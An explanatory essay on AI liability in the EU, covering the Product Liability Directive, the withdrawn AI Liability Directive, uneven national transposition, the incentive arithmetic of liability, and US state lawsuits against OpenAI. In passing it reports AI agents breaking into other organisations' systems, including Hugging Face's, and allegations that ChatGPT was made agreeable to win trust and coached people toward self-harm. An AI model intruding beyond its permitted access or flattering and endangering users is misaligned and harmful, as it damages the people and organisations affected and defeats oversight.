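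The same rule can have both effects, but the two views recommend different policies. A government could, for example, pay every victim of a faulty AI system from taxes. This would work very well if the aim were to spare patients from having to judge manufacturers, but it would fail to make manufacturers more trustworthy, because carelessness would cost them nothing.

Someone who wants liability to support trust should want whoever could have prevented the harm to pay for it, and want the public to be able to see who paid. Someone who thinks liability replaces trust should care most that payment is quick and certain, and should not count the resulting uptake of AI as a sign of trust. They should also worry more about gaps in the rules, because patients who have stopped judging whether manufacturers are trustworthy have no other protection where sanctions don't apply.

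### When paying for harm changes conduct

Suppose the manufacturer of the triage program could check each hospital's results for women every year, at a cost of €900 per hospital. The check would cut the yearly chance of a €50,000 harm from 4% to 1%, which would lower the expected harm from €2,000 to €500. The check is worth making because it would prevent €1,500 of expected harm for €900.

The manufacturer, however, will compare the €900 with its own saving:

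firm's saving = share of valid claims that victims win × fall in the chance of harm × size of the harm

| Valid claims that victims win | Firm expects to pay without the check | Firm expects to pay with the check | Firm's saving | Does it spend the €900? | Loss that patients still bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | €800 | €200 | €600 | No | €1,200 |
| 80% | €1,600 | €400 | €1,200 | Yes | €100 |

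The firm makes the check only if victims win more than 60% of valid claims. A rule that makes claims easier to prove can therefore lead the firm to make the check, even if no patient ever hears of the rule.

In the last column, raising the share from 40% to 80% cuts the patients' expected loss by €1,100. Better compensation accounts for €800 of this, and would make it safer to rely on even a careless manufacturer. The other €300 comes from the manufacturer taking more care, and only this effect makes the manufacturer more trustworthy.

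The calculation assumes that every victim sues. If only half do, an 80% success rate has the same effect on the firm as a 40% rate, and the firm skips the check. The calculation also assumes that the firm can pay. A start-up with only €20,000 to lose would save at most €480 by making the check, so it would skip the check too. Insurance ensures that victims are paid, but it gives the firm a reason to take care only if the insurer charges careless firms more.

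Making claims easier to prove can also help people win invalid ones. If a firm has to pay for heart attacks that its program did not cause, being more careful won't reduce what it owes, and it may raise its prices or leave the market. This is the best reason not to make proof as easy as possible.

### The Product Liability Directive

The EU's main liability law for AI is Directive 2024/2853, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024). It replaces a 1985 directive and makes clear that software is a product, whether people install it or use it online. It covers AI systems in every category of the AI Act, including spam filters, but not free and open-source software supplied outside a business. In a recital, the legislators wrote that the revision would encourage the "roll-out and uptake" of new technologies, including AI, much as the Commission had argued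 that trust would.

Liability under the directive does not depend on fault, so a manufacturer can't avoid liability by showing that it was careful. But the injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Suppose the woman with the aching jaw sues the manufacturer of the triage program. One wrong ranking won't prove a defect, since even a good program sometimes errs. She could argue that the public is entitled to expect a program that doesn't miss heart attacks much more often in women than in men, but she would need the manufacturer's data to show that this one does. The directive helps her in several ways:

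- If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the program was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if she shows that the program broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction injured her.
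- Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if such defects typically cause such injuries.
- If proof is still excessively difficult, for example because she would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system, she only has to show that a defect or the causal link is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions. It can't rely on a contract that excludes liability, and the nurse's failure to check the ranking doesn't reduce what it owes the patient. It also remains liable if it designed a program that can develop unexpected behaviour. These rules partly address Freiman's worry that people will blame the machine.

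A CE mark does not protect the manufacturer from liability, which matters because certification can miss defects. Following the law is a defence only if the legal requirements themselves caused the defect.

Disclosure helps her only if the evidence exists, and a manufacturer that never compared the program's results for women and men has no comparison to disclose. The AI Act should help, because it will require providers to look for such risks, and a court could treat a failure to do so as a breach of a mandatory safety rule. But the Digital Omnibus postponed that duty for emergency triage until December 2027, so before then she would have to find another rule that the manufacturer broke.

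The manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge available while it controlled the program. A manufacturer that can still send out updates remains in control, so it has to keep up with research after the sale. If no researcher had yet noticed the weakness, the woman might get no compensation even though she did nothing wrong.

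Liability could discourage manufacturers from admitting faults if they fear that a repair will count against them in court. The directive partly prevents this, because a court cannot find a program defective merely because its maker later improved it. The directive also requires states to publish final judgments from their higher courts and the Commission to collect them in a public database, which helps outsiders learn from lawsuits.

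### Late and uneven national laws

The directive applies to products put on the market after 8 December 2026, and EU states have until 9 December to write it into national law. Victims need those national laws because they normally can't sue a company directly under a directive.

In September 2026, Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers who follow the directive closely, reported that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished transposing it. Twelve states had draft laws, seven had taken early steps, and five had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). But Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet introduced a bill in parliament, so at least one state seems certain to be late.

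The national laws will also differ. States generally may not make the rules stricter or looser, but Lanphear and colleagues found that Finland and Sweden had omitted the word "excessive" from their drafts, so claimants there might need to show only that proof was difficult. Finland will also keep its rule that manufacturers are liable for defects that nobody could have discovered. Lanphear and colleagues worry that claimants will sue in the country with the most favourable rules. In the example above, a small difference in how easily victims can prove a claim could decide whether the firm makes its yearly check.

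### Harms the directive leaves out

The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the loss of data not used for work. According to a recital, discrimination, privacy infringements and purely financial losses should not by themselves lead to liability.

The same kind of flaw can therefore have different legal consequences. A woman can claim under the directive for her injury if a triage program trained mainly on men's records misses her heart attack, but not for discrimination or lost salary if a hiring program trained mainly on men's careers rejects her. A welfare recipient whose payments stop because of a false alarm can't claim either, unless the experience makes her ill. Other laws may help the job applicant and the welfare recipient, but they don't get the directive's help with proof.

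AI agents that handle money raise the same problem. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses their AI agents cause. Under the directive, a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable if the agent injures someone, but not if it only loses their money.

Companies can't claim under the directive, because it compensates only natural persons. The AI company Hugging Face, for example, would have to use other laws to recover its losses from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

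### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, that could have helped with some of these cases. It would have applied where victims have to prove that someone was at fault. Article 1 of the proposal, in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496*, covered the burden of proof and the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. Under certain conditions, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the harmful output.

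Under the EU's withdrawn AI Liability Directive, for example, a rejected job applicant could have asked a court to make the software company disclose how its program treated people with career breaks. If she had shown that the company broke a relevant duty of care, the court might have presumed that this led to her low score. Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* (2025) gives discrimination in recruitment as an example of a case the directive would have made easier to pursue. EU equal-treatment law already shifts the burden of proof to an employer once an applicant shows facts that suggest discrimination, but the applicant may be unable to get those facts without disclosure.

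The proposal was milder than the strict liability that the European Parliament had requested in 2020 for operators of high-risk AI. Under strict liability, a victim does not have to prove fault or a defect. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the Parliament, also recommended strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single operator responsible. Victims would then win more of their valid claims, but operators would have to pay for harm that no reasonable precaution could have prevented.

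The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposed AI liability directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". US Vice President JD Vance had just criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor. In May, the European Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary, according to the Parliament's *AI liability directive* page. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025.

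Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, accused the Commission of choosing "a Wild West approach that only benefits Big Tech", as quoted by the law firm Wiggin. The technology industry association CCIA Europe, however, had argued that existing laws already protected people well and that overly broad liability rules could hamper AI in Europe.

Both sides also warned of fragmented national rules. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, argued that the directive would have led to different rules in different states, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). The uneven drafts for the Product Liability Directive give her argument some support, but withdrawing the proposal leaves national differences in place. A 2024 study for the Parliament had drawn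 the opposite conclusion from the same concern and recommended a regulation on software liability, which would apply directly in every state.

The dispute resumed in October 2026 after several incidents in which AI agents hacked other organisations. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green MEPs called for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable, and wanted the rules to cover testing and development too. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right MEP, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook.

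Kokalari's answer doesn't fully deal with compensation. A fine under the AI Act may make a company more careful, but it doesn't compensate the person it harmed. People who think liability only needs to improve companies' conduct might accept fines instead, if authorities impose them often enough, but fines can't satisfy people who want victims to be able to count on redress.

### Whether liability changes people's trust

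There seems to be little research on whether liability rules change people's trust in AI. The Commission relied on a survey of companies for its 2022 proposal. According to EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)496*, 43% of companies that planned to use AI but hadn't yet named liability as the most relevant external obstacle. The survey measured firms' worries about legal risk, not the public's trust. It also doesn't show which rules would help, since a hospital might welcome a law that makes manufacturers pay, but the same law might lead a manufacturer to delay its product.

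The Commission also looked for evidence about consumers. CEPS's *Behavioural Study on civil liability* page describes a project on consumers' attitudes to AI that included an online survey and was meant to inform the policy. Such a survey can show how people react to a rule researchers describe to them, but not whether they would notice the rule once it was law or believe that courts would apply it.

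*What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?* (2024) reports a study in which more than 450 people saw eight pairs of fictitious systems and said which of each pair they would be more likely to trust, and why. The study did not test liability rules, but its method could be adapted to do so. Participants could choose between two triage programs that differ only in whether the manufacturer has to pay for injuries, then say how careful they think each manufacturer is. If people prefer the program with liability but think both manufacturers are equally careful, liability is replacing trust, whereas if they also expect more care from the liable manufacturer, it is supporting trust.

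The closest finding so far comes from Max Planck Society research on welfare decisions, where a right of appeal raised trust only slightly. This result may not apply to liability, because an appeal corrects a decision rather than compensating someone for an injury.

### When a claim of safety leads to a lawsuit

Companies can also face lawsuits over what they say about their products. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their state courts under consumer protection laws, accusing it of presenting ChatGPT as safe when it was not. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the states say OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. They also allege that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and coached people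 to harm themselves or others.

Trust is central to the complaints. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports the states' argument that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to gain users' trust, then abused it. The states want penalties, damages and court orders requiring OpenAI to change the product, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Florida had brought a similar suit in June.

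OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT, such as parental controls and break reminders. It said no system can be perfect, but it would keep adding safeguards with experts' help and wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry. It had introduced a version for teenagers in August, and the states' allegations may all concern events before then. The states say it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous. They still have to prove their allegations in court.

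Whatever the courts decide in these suits, liability could make safety claims more believable. Suppose advertising a program as "independently tested for safety" brings any company €200,000 in extra profit, and a false claim carries a €1 million penalty. If a company that lies has a 30% chance of having to pay, the lie costs it €300,000 on average, which is more than it gains. An honest company with a 2% chance of losing in court by mistake expects to pay only €20,000, so it still profits from making the claim. Buyers then have some reason to believe the claim. If the penalty were only €500,000, lying would cost €150,000 on average and would still be profitable.

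Under the Product Liability Directive, courts must also consider how a company presents a product when they decide what safety people are entitled to expect. If a manufacturer advertises its triage program as equally accurate for women and men, a woman can more easily argue that she was entitled to expect equal accuracy. The manufacturer can't protect itself just by listing every possible error in the manual, because a warning doesn't make a defective product safe.

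Companies may respond to liability rules by making vaguer claims. A court can check whether a company ran the tests it advertised, but it would struggle to decide whether a program is "trustworthy". American courts often treat such general praise as sales talk. A legislator who wants companies to answer for using the word could require them to state, next to it, what they tested, on whom and with what result.
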